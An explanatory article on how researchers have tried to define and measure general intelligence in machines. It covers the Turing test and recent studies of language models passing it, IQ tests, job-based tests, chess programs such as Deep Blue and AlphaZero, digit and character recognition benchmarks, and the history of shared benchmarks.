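# Measuring general intelligence across environments, and the problem of narrow benchmarks

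## Defining intelligence by a test

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. It differs from skill at a single task that a person has practised or that a programmer has built a machine to perform. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have wanted to measure general intelligence in machines since the field began, but they have never agreed on what it is. Instead, they have usually picked a test and treated success at it as intelligence. Machines then passed several of these tests while remaining unable to do much else. The most common remedy has been to judge a system's intelligence by how well it performs, or how quickly it learns, in many different settings.

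The disagreement over how to define intelligence is older than AI. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) opens with the psychologist Robert Sternberg's remark that there seem to be "almost as many definitions of intelligence as there were experts". Lewis Terman, who brought intelligence testing to American schools, equated intelligence with abstract thinking. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern test, called it judgement or good sense, and others defined it as adjustment to one's surroundings. An engineer working from Terman's definition would build a different machine from an engineer working from Binet's, and neither could easily show that their machine had improved from one year to the next.

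An operational definition defines a concept by the procedure used to measure it. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, takes the idea from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who wrote in 1935 of "the performance which we execute to make known a concept". For example, a licensing office treats being able to drive as passing the driving test, so it does not have to settle what good driving is before issuing a licence. Such a definition is neither true nor false, but it can be bad. Chen follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in judging definitions by how close they stay to the ordinary meaning of the word, how exact they are, how useful they are in finding scientific laws and how simple they are. Defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres would be exact, but far from the word's ordinary meaning.

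The driving test also illustrates most of the terms used in this subject. The learner is the *agent*, which receives observations (the road, the mirrors, the speedometer) and chooses actions (steering, braking). The car and the streets are the *environment*, which the agent acts in and which gives it a new observation after each action. The examiner's marks are the *reward*, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, like a standard route and marking sheet, that researchers use to compare systems. *Generalisation* is doing well on cases that differ from those the agent practised, such as another town, or the same town in snow. A learner who has memorised the examiner's route may pass without generalising at all, and would get the same licence as one who can drive well elsewhere.

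Reward makes it possible to test subjects who cannot follow instructions. Experimenters cannot explain the task to a rat in a maze, so they put food at the end. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) adopted the same method for machines, since a tester cannot assume that a machine understands language. They also noted that a poor score may mean either that the subject could not solve the task or that it never found out what the task was.

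AI researchers had a practical reason to define intelligence by a test, because without a way to measure it they would have trouble knowing whether they had made progress. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, judged tests partly by whether they help researchers make progress. The three early proposals below each offered a procedure that almost anyone could understand, but each also ran into a case where the procedure did not measure what it was supposed to.

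### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" If the answer depended on how people commonly use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it. Turing found that absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

In Turing's imitation game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both, reads their typed answers, and must work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version that later researchers came to treat as standard, the interrogator talks to one human and one machine, both claiming to be human, and must pick out the human.

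Typed conversation hides looks, voice and strength but lets the interrogator ask about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness pauses for about thirty seconds before answering 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721. Whether or not Turing intended the error, it shows that the game penalises a machine for adding instantly and correctly, because the interrogator could then tell it from a person.

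Turing recognised a version of this difficulty. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and so lose the game. He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could be built that played well. This treats the game as a sufficient sign of intelligence but not a necessary one. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle denied that it is sufficient. As Legg and Hutter (2007) summarise their argument in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, a machine could in principle pass by looking up its replies in an enormous table. However, no such table could exist in practice, and the same argument would apply to any test that looks only at behaviour. The objection that the game measures resemblance to people has proved more damaging, because there is now evidence on it.

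That evidence comes from Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first circulated in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The machines included GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, both large language models (systems that learn to produce language from very large amounts of text), and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check whether interrogators were paying attention. Some of the models received only background information and brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also given the persona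 of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. If interrogators could not tell the two apart, the share would be about 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
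| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the humans did. Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and required each game to last fifteen minutes. GPT-5, used because GPT-4.5 had been discontinued, won 59% of its games, LLaMa won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%.

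Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. People often mistake this prediction for the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular individuals, distinguishes the two. GPT-4.5 with its persona easily met the prediction, since interrogators identified the human in only 27% of its games. Turing's own criterion strictly requires a comparison with the error rate in the man-woman game, which Jones and Bergen did not run. They compared the results with guessing, as the standard version of the test does, and the machines passed by that measure.

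A sceptic may object that the researchers wrote the persona. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs some instruction, and that a language model with none would identify itself as one. They also point out that a machine cannot win half its games on stylistic tricks alone, because each win requires it to seem more human than a real person. But the models did much worse when they had to work out how to seem human. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen suggested that they lacked the ability to work this out.

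A later experiment makes that objection look weaker. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran the game in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. The model wrote its own role instructions from the description given to the human players, and the researchers added only a rule about the length of its answers. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The researchers had predicted that Finnish judges would identify the machine, since Finnish is scarce in training data and its spoken form differs considerably from the written one. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. These results give no sign that judges could reliably tell the model from a human, though so small a sample could easily miss a modest ability to do so. Judges did worst when they relied on language, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human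 player and the model could write it.

In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the most accurate reasons for judging a witness human was that it did *not* know something. Some interrogators picked ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. ELIZA, a few hand-written rules from the 1960s, scored about as well as GPT-4o without a persona, which is absurd as a ranking of intelligence. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. Humanlikeness and intelligence were easy to confuse in 1950, when a lack of intelligence was probably the main thing that would have exposed a machine.

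### Intelligence tests

Psychologists already had tests that scored intelligence, and it seemed natural to give such tests to machines. Binet's test of 1905 consisted of thirty short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, comparing weights, counting coins and remembering digits. He compared each child's result with those of other children the same age. The intelligence quotient, or IQ, was originally the age level at which a child performed divided by the child's actual age, times 100, so a ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern testers fit the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100, so an IQ still measures how someone performs relative to other people.

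In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence operationally, as what intelligence tests measure. He meant this circular-sounding definition as a starting point. As Chen recounts, Boring admitted that it was narrow and proposed keeping it only until further observation allowed researchers to extend it.

He had a reason for thinking the tests measured something. The British psychologist Charles Spearman had found in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. Psychologists call this pattern of correlations the positive manifold. Spearman explained it by supposing that every score has two parts,

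score on test *i* = *aᵢ* × *g* + *sᵢ*,

where *g* is a general factor common to all the tests, *aᵢ* is the weight of that factor in test *i*, and *sᵢ* is an ability special to that test. If all the quantities are on a standard scale and the special abilities are unrelated to *g* and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their weights. Tests with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 should correlate at 0.4. Add up a person's scores on many varied tests and the special abilities tend to cancel out, which leaves mostly *g*. This is how thirty scraps of schoolroom business can predict something as large as later academic success, as IQ scores do fairly well.

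A very small computer program created a problem for defining intelligence by a test. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes about 960 lines of Perl that began as an undergraduate project. The program identified the type of question from keywords such as "number" and "sequence". For a number series, it then tried familiar patterns, including equal steps, equal ratios, squares and the Fibonacci series. For word puzzles, such as finding the two letters that complete *ma*, *fa* and *chara*, it searched a list of about 25,000 words. It averaged 96.27 across twelve tests, close to the human mean, and scored above 100 on eight of them.

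Sanghi and Dowe helped the program by rewording most of the questions by hand before entering them. When it could not handle a question at all, such as one with pictures, they gave it the average score for a random guess, which is a quarter of a mark if there were four options. Its scores ranged from 112.5 on one of the tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck to 59 on a test that relied more on language and general knowledge. A small change in the wording of a question could make the program fail to answer it correctly.

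These aids make the program look better than it is, but they explain little of the test's failure. When a person scores 107 on a set of number series, an employer can reasonably infer that the person could learn bookkeeping, because in people the two abilities go together. That inference fails for the Perl program, which has the special abilities but no general one behind them. Legg and Hutter attribute the failure to an unstated assumption behind every human test, that the subject is not just a collection of routines written for the usual IQ questions. Psychologists never had to check this assumption because it holds for all people.

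Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, explained that the program was meant to demonstrate this. They were answering the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who had challenged AI researchers the year before to submit their systems to a battery of IQ tests that he and his colleagues would devise. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed that such a battery would be better than chess or a quiz show, and they accepted that psychologists could find items their program would fail. But a set of items chosen because machines fail them, like a CAPTCHA, separates people from the machines of that year and has to be replaced when machines improve.

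They also had a statistical objection. A correlation is a property of a particular population. There is an obvious population of people to sample, but nobody can say what an average machine is, and a programmer can write one that fails every easy item and gets the hard ones right. Spearman's finding about people therefore does not justify reading a machine's IQ score as a measure of *g*. Whether machines have a general factor of their own is a separate dispute. Chen adds a problem specific to systems that learn from huge collections of text. A system whose training data happened to include material much like the test could outscore a more capable one, and the collections are so large that it is very hard to check for such material.

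### Human work

Another family of definitions starts from what people do rather than from a written test. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, described the field in 1968 as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. This description is convenient because it lets researchers get on with building things, but it is far too broad. Long multiplication requires intelligence in a person, yet a pocket calculator does it better. Legg and Hutter observe that people once considered feats of memory and arithmetic hallmarks of human intelligence, and that these are now trivial for machines. Minsky's description identifies tasks by how people do them, but a machine may do them in a way that is useless for anything else.

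Nils Nilsson, another early figure in the field, tried to fix this in 2005 with a much more demanding test, which he called the employment test. He argued that machines with human-level intelligence could do most of the work that people are paid to do. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, lists his test alongside others that require a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house or to enrol at a university and earn a degree. MIRI ranks the employment test as the most demanding of these. In lecture slides that present his test alongside Turing's, Nilsson's sample jobs include convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer.

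A machine gains nothing by faking typing errors if its task is to clean a hotel room, and the jobs on the list require such different abilities that no single trick will work for all of them. The test can also measure partial progress, since one can count the jobs that machines have mastered, whereas the imitation game gives a pass or a fail. Its results matter even to people who have no interest in the definition of intelligence.

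But a thousand machines, each built for one occupation, could together do all the work on Nilsson's list without any of them being general. Nilsson knew this and argued against that approach. He wanted a single educable system that could learn a job as a new employee does. This requirement is sensible, but it changes the definition to the ability to learn new work, and counting the jobs that machines already do does not measure that ability.

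The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. Washing machines ended most scrubbing of clothes by hand, but they don't have a laundress's other abilities. Automation of an occupation is therefore poor evidence that a machine has the abilities of the people who used to do it. A test could avoid this problem by keeping the job the same and having a machine do it. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes something close to this, in which a machine or a skilled professional must do work using a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. This addresses Davis's point for office work but leaves out physical work, such as that in the hotel room.

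### What the definitions have in common

Legg and Hutter based their definition of intelligence on a survey of some 70 existing ones from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers. They found three recurring features: intelligence is a property of an agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into a one-sentence definition, on which intelligence is a measure of how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

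Legg and Hutter's sentence clearly draws on earlier definitions. The psychologist Dean Simonton had described abilities that lead to successful adaptation to a wide range of environments, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had written of achieving complex goals in complex environments. Other definitions are less similar. Terman's was abstract thinking and L. L. Thurstone's was the capacity to inhibit an instinct. Both go on inside a person, and neither definition mentions a range of environments. Legg and Hutter answer that their sentence implicitly includes learning and understanding, since an agent without them would not succeed in many environments. That is plausible, but it makes understanding matter only through its results, and a critic who sides with Searle about the enormous table will not accept it.

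The sentence explains the failures above rather well, because none of these systems has shown that it can reach goals across a wide range of environments. The Perl program succeeds in one narrow environment, the printed IQ question, and the calculator in another. A machine that wins the imitation game has shown that it can reach one goal, seeming human, in conversation with strangers.

Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition gives no procedure for testing a machine. "A wide range of environments" could mean ten video games or every job in the economy, and two testers who choose differently may rank the same machines in opposite orders. In 2002, Hassan Masum and colleagues had already proposed defining intelligence empirically as doing well at a broad range of tasks, but they acknowledged that they could not yet say which tasks to use. In their review of machine tests, Legg and Hutter called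 that approach incomplete because someone still has to decide what the tasks are, and how broad and how important each one is. Their own solution was a formula that covers every environment a computer could simulate.

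## Why skill at chess or reading digits does not show general ability

Legg and Hutter ask for success in a wide range of environments because they doubt that success in one shows general ability. That doubt needs an argument, since people routinely infer general ability from a single skill. Someone who hears that a stranger is a chess master will probably guess that the stranger is clever, and for decades many AI researchers hoped to draw the same conclusion about a machine. They compared their systems on *narrow benchmarks*, which consist of one task or a group of closely related tasks, such as chess or reading handwritten digits. In this section, *skill* means the level of performance at a task, however the system achieved it.

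1. People acquire skill at chess by using general abilities, such as learning and planning, that also serve them elsewhere. In people, therefore, the skill is evidence of the abilities.
2. A machine can have the same skill without those abilities, because engineers can build the skill in or supply enough data to make up for weak learning.
3. So skill at chess is not, by itself, evidence that a machine has general abilities.

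The AI researcher François Chollet defends this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He observes that "no one is born knowing chess", so a person who plays well must have learned to. He also holds that developers can give a machine skill by building in knowledge and supplying data.

The conclusion concerns evidence. A chess machine might have general abilities as well, but one would have to look beyond its chess to find out. The strength of the evidence is a ratio of two probabilities:

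P(skill, given general ability) / P(skill, given no general ability).

How strongly skill at chess indicates general ability depends on a ratio: the probability of playing well with general ability, divided by the probability of playing well without it. For people, the second probability is close to zero, because nobody plays well without having learned, so the ratio is large. Every narrow machine that plays well is a reason to raise the second probability for machines. When the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the skill is no evidence of general ability.

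### Chess skill in people

Chess skill correlates only modestly with cognitive ability in people. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24. At that correlation, a player one standard deviation above the average player in chess skill should score about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on tests of cognitive ability, or less than four IQ points. Among players with official rankings, the correlation between chess skill and fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) was only 0.14.

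These figures probably understate the connection between chess skill and cognitive ability, since some of the studies covered only a narrow range of both. Comparing players with non-players avoids part of that problem. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) report that players scored half a standard deviation higher in overall cognitive ability, or seven to eight IQ points.

Learning chess does not seem to produce this advantage. Sala and Gobet also pooled experiments in which children received chess lessons. These children gained about a third of a standard deviation more than the control groups on cognitive and academic tests, but in nearly all of the experiments the control group had no new activity. The one study that gave the control group another activity found a gain of only 0.10 standard deviations. It seems more likely that able people take up chess and do well at it.

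Practice mostly gives players knowledge of chess, including tens of thousands of familiar arrangements of pieces. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* reports that players' ratings correlated with the average size of the largest groups of pieces they remembered when the positions came from real games, but not when the pieces were placed at random.

The first premise holds only in a limited form, but that is enough for the argument. A chess rating is a poor measure of a person's intelligence, and chess skill is narrow even in a human master. But the master had to learn a difficult game from nothing, and someone who can do that can usually learn other difficult things too.

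### How Deep Blue got its skill

Early researchers hoped that a chess machine would have to work somewhat like a human player. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon, who had written a chess program, suggested that anyone who devised a successful one would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". But they wanted the machine to make good moves for the right reasons, by simulating human thought, as Ensmenger recounts in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011).

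Ensmenger's history takes its title from the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who said in 1965 that chess was the Drosophila, or fruit fly, of artificial intelligence. Geneticists study fruit flies because the flies are cheap to keep and breed quickly, and what they learn applies to other animals. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, took up the comparison. He thought chess could similarly reveal the mechanisms of intelligence, which is different from using it to rank machines by how well they play.

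Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, met the 1958 goal without meeting the condition. It relied on minimax, a search procedure that lists the machine's legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, the machine's replies to those, and so on to some depth. The procedure scores the position at the end of each line, with higher scores for positions that are better for the machine. It then works backwards to give each move the machine could make now a value, assuming that the machine will always choose the highest score available and the opponent the lowest.

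A typical chess position has about 38 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means considering about 3 billion positions. Alpha–beta pruning eliminates most of them. For example, if the opponent can answer a move by winning the machine's queen for nothing, the machine can reject that move without examining the other replies. Even so, no computer can follow every line to the end of the game, so it has to score positions with an evaluation function, a formula based on features such as which pieces remain and how exposed the king is.

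Deep Blue was very good at both searching and evaluating positions. Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001) gives its speed as 200 million positions a second, compared with 2 for a human player. The knowledge in its evaluation function came from people. Its designers aimed to put every evaluation term in the chess books onto the chip, plus extra terms for every known weakness of computer players, according to their slides from Hot Chips, a conference on processor design. The machine had 480 of these chips, which only generated and evaluated chess moves, and it could not have played draughts unless somebody wrote another program for it.

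A good deal of general intelligence went into Deep Blue's play, but that intelligence belonged to the engineers and to the masters who wrote the chess books. Chollet describes the mistake of crediting it to the machine as confusing the process of intelligence with the artefact that the process produces. The two are hard to separate in a person, because the same brain does the learning and the playing.

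In *AI as Sport*, a review published a month after Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov, McCarthy (1997) expressed disappointment with computer chess. He compared it to a genetics that had spent its efforts since 1910 on breeding racing fruit flies: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He listed three things human players do that the programmers had given up or never managed. People look only at promising moves, dismiss a move if a similar one has already failed in a parallel position, and divide the board into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, thinking about each part before considering how they interact.

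He illustrated the last of these with a chessboard 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He argued that people would play almost as well on it as on the usual board, but that a program like those of 1997 would have too many possible moves to search deeply. Two systems that seem equal on the ordinary board could therefore perform differently on the wider one.

### Reading digits and letters

Chess programs of Deep Blue's generation got their skill mainly from engineering, but a program that reads handwritten digits can get its skill mainly from data. The standard test is MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images, each showing one digit written by a US Census Bureau employee or a high-school student. A program trains on 60,000 of them with the correct answers attached, then names the digit in each of the remaining 10,000. Its score is the percentage it gets wrong.

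Yann LeCun and his colleagues compared many methods on this test in 1998. A linear formula that adds up weighted pixel values got 12% of the test pictures wrong. A method that stores all the training pictures and copies the answers of the ones most like the new picture got 5% wrong. LeNet-5, a neural network of a type described below, got about 1% wrong. Researchers kept reusing the same test pictures, and by 2012 the best systems got only 0.23% wrong.

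The second of these methods only looks up similar pictures, which no one would call understanding digits, yet it is right 95% of the time. It works because, with 6,000 examples of each digit, most new sevens look a lot like a seven already in the set.

Even a nearly perfect digit classifier can do little else. It computes a score for each of the ten digits and picks the digit with the highest score. It will pick a digit even if the picture shows a letter A or a shoe. It cannot read 37 unless another program first separates the 3 from the 7, and it has no information about which of the two is larger. A child who reads digits this well can usually also copy them and count, and can learn a new symbol when a teacher draws it on the board.

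The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought, however, that a program would need general intelligence to handle letterforms as flexibly as people do. Readers recognise the "a" in a newspaper, the one on a heavy-metal album cover and the one a child makes out of twigs, even though the three may share no obvious feature.

*Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics* (Hofstadter, 1982) discusses Metafont, a system by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that draws letters according to adjustable settings. Hofstadter denied that any machine with a finite number of such settings could produce every possible A and nothing else. A program could easily produce every A by printing all possible patterns of dots, but it would also print "pictures of frogs, octopi, grandmothers". The hard part is writing a second program that keeps only the A's. Hofstadter compared this to Gödel's theorem, which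 shows that no consistent formal system of sufficient power can prove all the truths of arithmetic.

He admitted that the comparison was a metaphor and not a proof. He also said that no finite entity, living or not, could produce all the A's, so the comparison applies to people too and cannot show that they have something machines lack. He does show, fairly convincingly, that "every style" is an open-ended requirement and that no fixed set of pictures covers it.

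Later results only partly support Hofstadter. *Metamagical Themas, 40 Years Later* (2022), a blog post that looks back at his essays, credits him with foreseeing the importance of letter recognition, one of the first tasks at which modern neural networks did well. But those networks were narrow, so their success showed that reading ordinary handwriting does not require general intelligence. MNIST does not refute his stronger claim, that recognizing letters in every style does require it. Only a narrow program that could handle the twigs and the album cover would refute that claim, since a general model's success on them would be consistent with his view.

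A more demanding test is whether a machine can learn a new character from one example. People can learn a new kind of visual object this way, but Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum noted in *One-shot learning by inverting a compositional causal process* that learning algorithms typically needed hundreds or thousands of examples. Their Omniglot collection has 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people, whereas MNIST has ten characters with thousands of examples each. In the main task, the subject sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and must pick out another drawing of it from a set of 20 characters.

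*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes a program that could recognise a new handwritten character from one example as well as people can. The program treats a character as a short set of instructions for drawing it, which specify strokes, parts of strokes and how they join. Given a picture, it searches for the instructions that best explain it, and it recognises a second drawing if the same instructions could have produced it. People made mistakes on about 4.5% of trials, the program on 3.3% and a standard neural network on 13.5%. The program could also draw new versions of a character, and judges often could not tell these from human drawings.

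Omniglot is a better test than MNIST because subjects have to learn something during it. But the second premise still applies, because quick learning within one domain can be as much a product of engineering as skill at chess. Lake and his colleagues built into their program the idea that characters consist of pen strokes, and the program learned from other alphabets what strokes are usually like. That knowledge lets it learn a Tibetan letter from one example but would be useless for learning a card game.

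*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019), a progress report after three years, found notable improvement on the one-example task, but researchers had also adopted new procedures that made the task easier. There was less progress on the other four tasks, which include drawing new examples and inventing new characters. Lake and his colleagues had wanted one model to perform all five tasks, but most groups had worked on the one-example task, which looks most like an ordinary benchmark.

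### General methods and general models

One good objection to the argument from Deep Blue and MNIST is that work on narrow tasks has produced general methods. LeNet-5 is a *convolutional network*, which passes the same small pattern detectors over every part of a picture and combines what they find into larger patterns. LeCun and his colleagues developed this design largely for reading digits. Other researchers later used the same design to recognise animals in photographs and tumours in medical scans, because edges and corners matter in those pictures too.

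AlphaZero, a system that Google DeepMind presented in full in 2018, is an even better example. It learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) with one algorithm. Its programmers gave it the rules of each game, but no human games or advice from books. A neural network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search uses those estimates to look ahead and choose a move. AlphaZero plays against itself, then adjusts the network's estimates to better match the search's choices and the game's result. Better estimates improve the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

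After nine hours of self-play on a very large number of processors, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, the leading conventional program of the time. In a match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost 6. It examined about a thousandth as many positions a second as Stockfish, which restored part of what McCarthy thought computer chess had lost, a search that concentrates on promising moves. Ensmenger had written in 2011 that computer chess, unlike research on the fruit fly, had no revival. AlphaZero looks a lot like one, and Kasparov took it as a sign that chess was still useful for studying cognition.

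Narrow tasks can be good places to do research, as the objection says, but the score on a narrow task does not reveal whether the method is general. AlphaZero's match against Stockfish showed only that it was the stronger chess player. DeepMind had to try the algorithm on Go to find out that it worked there too.

A general algorithm is also different from a general player. DeepMind used the same algorithm for several games but trained a separate network for each, and the one that played chess could not play Go. The chess network learned differently from people, by playing about 44 million games against itself. A person playing one game a minute without sleep would need more than eighty years to play that many. The algorithm depended on exact rules, two opponents and a board that both could see in full, and hardly any job meets those conditions.

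This argument is harder to apply to large language models. A single model can translate, write software, solve mathematical problems and read handwriting, and nobody engineered these skills one at a time. If one training process produces them all, models that are good at one difficult task may well tend to be good at others, much as people do. The second premise is that a machine *can* get a skill without general abilities, which does not imply that every machine with that skill got it that way.

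In its simplest form, the argument claims too much, because skill at one task can be evidence of a machine's general ability if one knows enough about how the machine acquired that skill. But a score alone doesn't show this. Developers also train general models heavily on particular kinds of task, and an outsider who sees a high score in chess or mathematics often cannot tell how much of it came from such training. The evidence that these models are fairly general comes from people trying them on thousands of different tasks.

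### The AI effect

People tend to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once machines succeed at it, which is known as the *AI effect*. The historian Pamela McCorduck, whom Chollet quotes, described a chorus of critics who responded to each success, from playing good checkers onwards, with "that's not thinking". In *Happy Deep Blue Day*, Davies (2006) repeats a joke among researchers that AI stands for "Almost Implemented". The complaint is that critics keep changing the standard, so no machine can ever meet it.

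In 1950 Claude Shannon, the mathematician who published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, wrote that solving computer chess would force people either to admit that mechanised thinking was possible or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Most people restricted the concept, and Hofstadter did so publicly. In 1979 he had speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. By 1996, when an earlier version of Deep Blue had taken a game from Kasparov, he had changed his mind: "My God, I used to think chess required thought". He added that Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could play chess without deep thought, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

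Hofstadter's change of mind looks more like a correct update than a moved goalpost. In terms of the ratio above, he had believed that a narrow machine was very unlikely to play great chess, and he gave up that belief when he saw one do it. Keeping it would have meant concluding that Deep Blue had general intelligence, which would have been stranger.

Deep Blue's narrowness is a much better reason to doubt its intelligence than the simplicity of its operations. People often say that the machine was not intelligent because it only carried out simple operations very fast. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, objected that brains are also made of operations with no intelligence in them. If understanding how a system works were enough to show that it isn't intelligent, advances in neuroscience would count against human intelligence. Deep Blue's narrowness would count against it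 even if nobody knew how it worked.

It is also a mistake to give up one task as the test of intelligence and rely entirely on the next. McCarthy thought that computers played Go badly because the game requires a player to divide the board into parts, which programmers did not know how to make computers do. AlphaZero learned to play Go well without being told to divide the board. Its network may have learned to do something similar, but its programmers did not have to solve McCarthy's problem first. Anyone who had decided in 1997 that Go, rather than chess, was the real test of intelligence would have had to give up that test too twenty years later.

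Critics can guard against the charge of changing the standard after a machine meets it by saying in advance what else the machine should be able to do if its skill comes from a general ability. For example, a person who plays well on the ordinary chessboard can immediately play on McCarthy's wide one, and it is fair to ask whether a machine can too, without another nine hours of training.

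## Why the field kept measuring single tasks

Other researchers made complaints similar to McCarthy's. In 1995 the computer scientist Lorenza Saitta objected that benchmarks let researchers publish dull papers about small improvements to existing methods. In 2012 Kiri Wagstaff observed that many researchers had competed to build the best classifier of irises or mushrooms, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) quotes both complaints in a longer argument against the practice. Narrow benchmarks spread anyway, because they had revived research funding at a bad time for the field and served several useful purposes very cheaply.

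### The common task method

In the early 1980s, language researchers had no agreed test data. Groups that measured their systems at all often compared a system only with its own earlier version. Funding then collapsed in the AI winter. Charles Wayne, a manager at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, revived funding in the mid-1980s with a programme centred on evaluation. According to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Fred Jelinek at IBM did much to develop the evaluation procedure, and IBM supplied data.

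The procedure became known as the common task method, or common task framework. In its full form it works like this:

1. An organiser chooses a task and specifies what a system must produce, such as the words spoken in a recording.
2. The organiser collects examples with correct answers and divides them into a training set, which everyone receives, and a test set, which a referee keeps hidden.
3. Competitors build systems using the training set and submit them to the referee.
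4. The referee runs every system on the test set and gives each one a score by the same formula, such as the percentage of words it got wrong.
5. The organiser publishes a ranking.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses MNIST to illustrate the modern version of the method, in which a public leaderboard ranks the models. Anyone can download the MNIST test digits with their answers, so researchers score their own models. As the method spread, many benchmarks stopped using hidden test sets.

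Testing systems on the same task and data made their results comparable. When the US government began its FERET programme for face recognition in 1993, few developers had reported results on a shared set of photographs, and buyers had no informed way to choose between systems. Raji and colleagues report that such testing also let speech and translation researchers get new experimental results every hour, rather than about twice a year.

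A single agreed number also let the field rely less on peer review and other slow ways of judging work, as Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) note in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*. Rich institutions could pay for collecting and labelling the data, which made it easier for others to take part.

The hidden test set also helped protect against self-deception. Critics had accused researchers of letting glamorous theories distract them from actual performance. Researchers who believe in a theory can easily find examples that suit it, but they cannot choose the examples in a referee's test set.

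A shared test can also persuade people who dislike a method. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a stigma around deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. He credits striking results on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, with starting to change minds, and thinks that without them the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning. This is a strong point in favour of narrow benchmarks, since large language models are deep neural networks.

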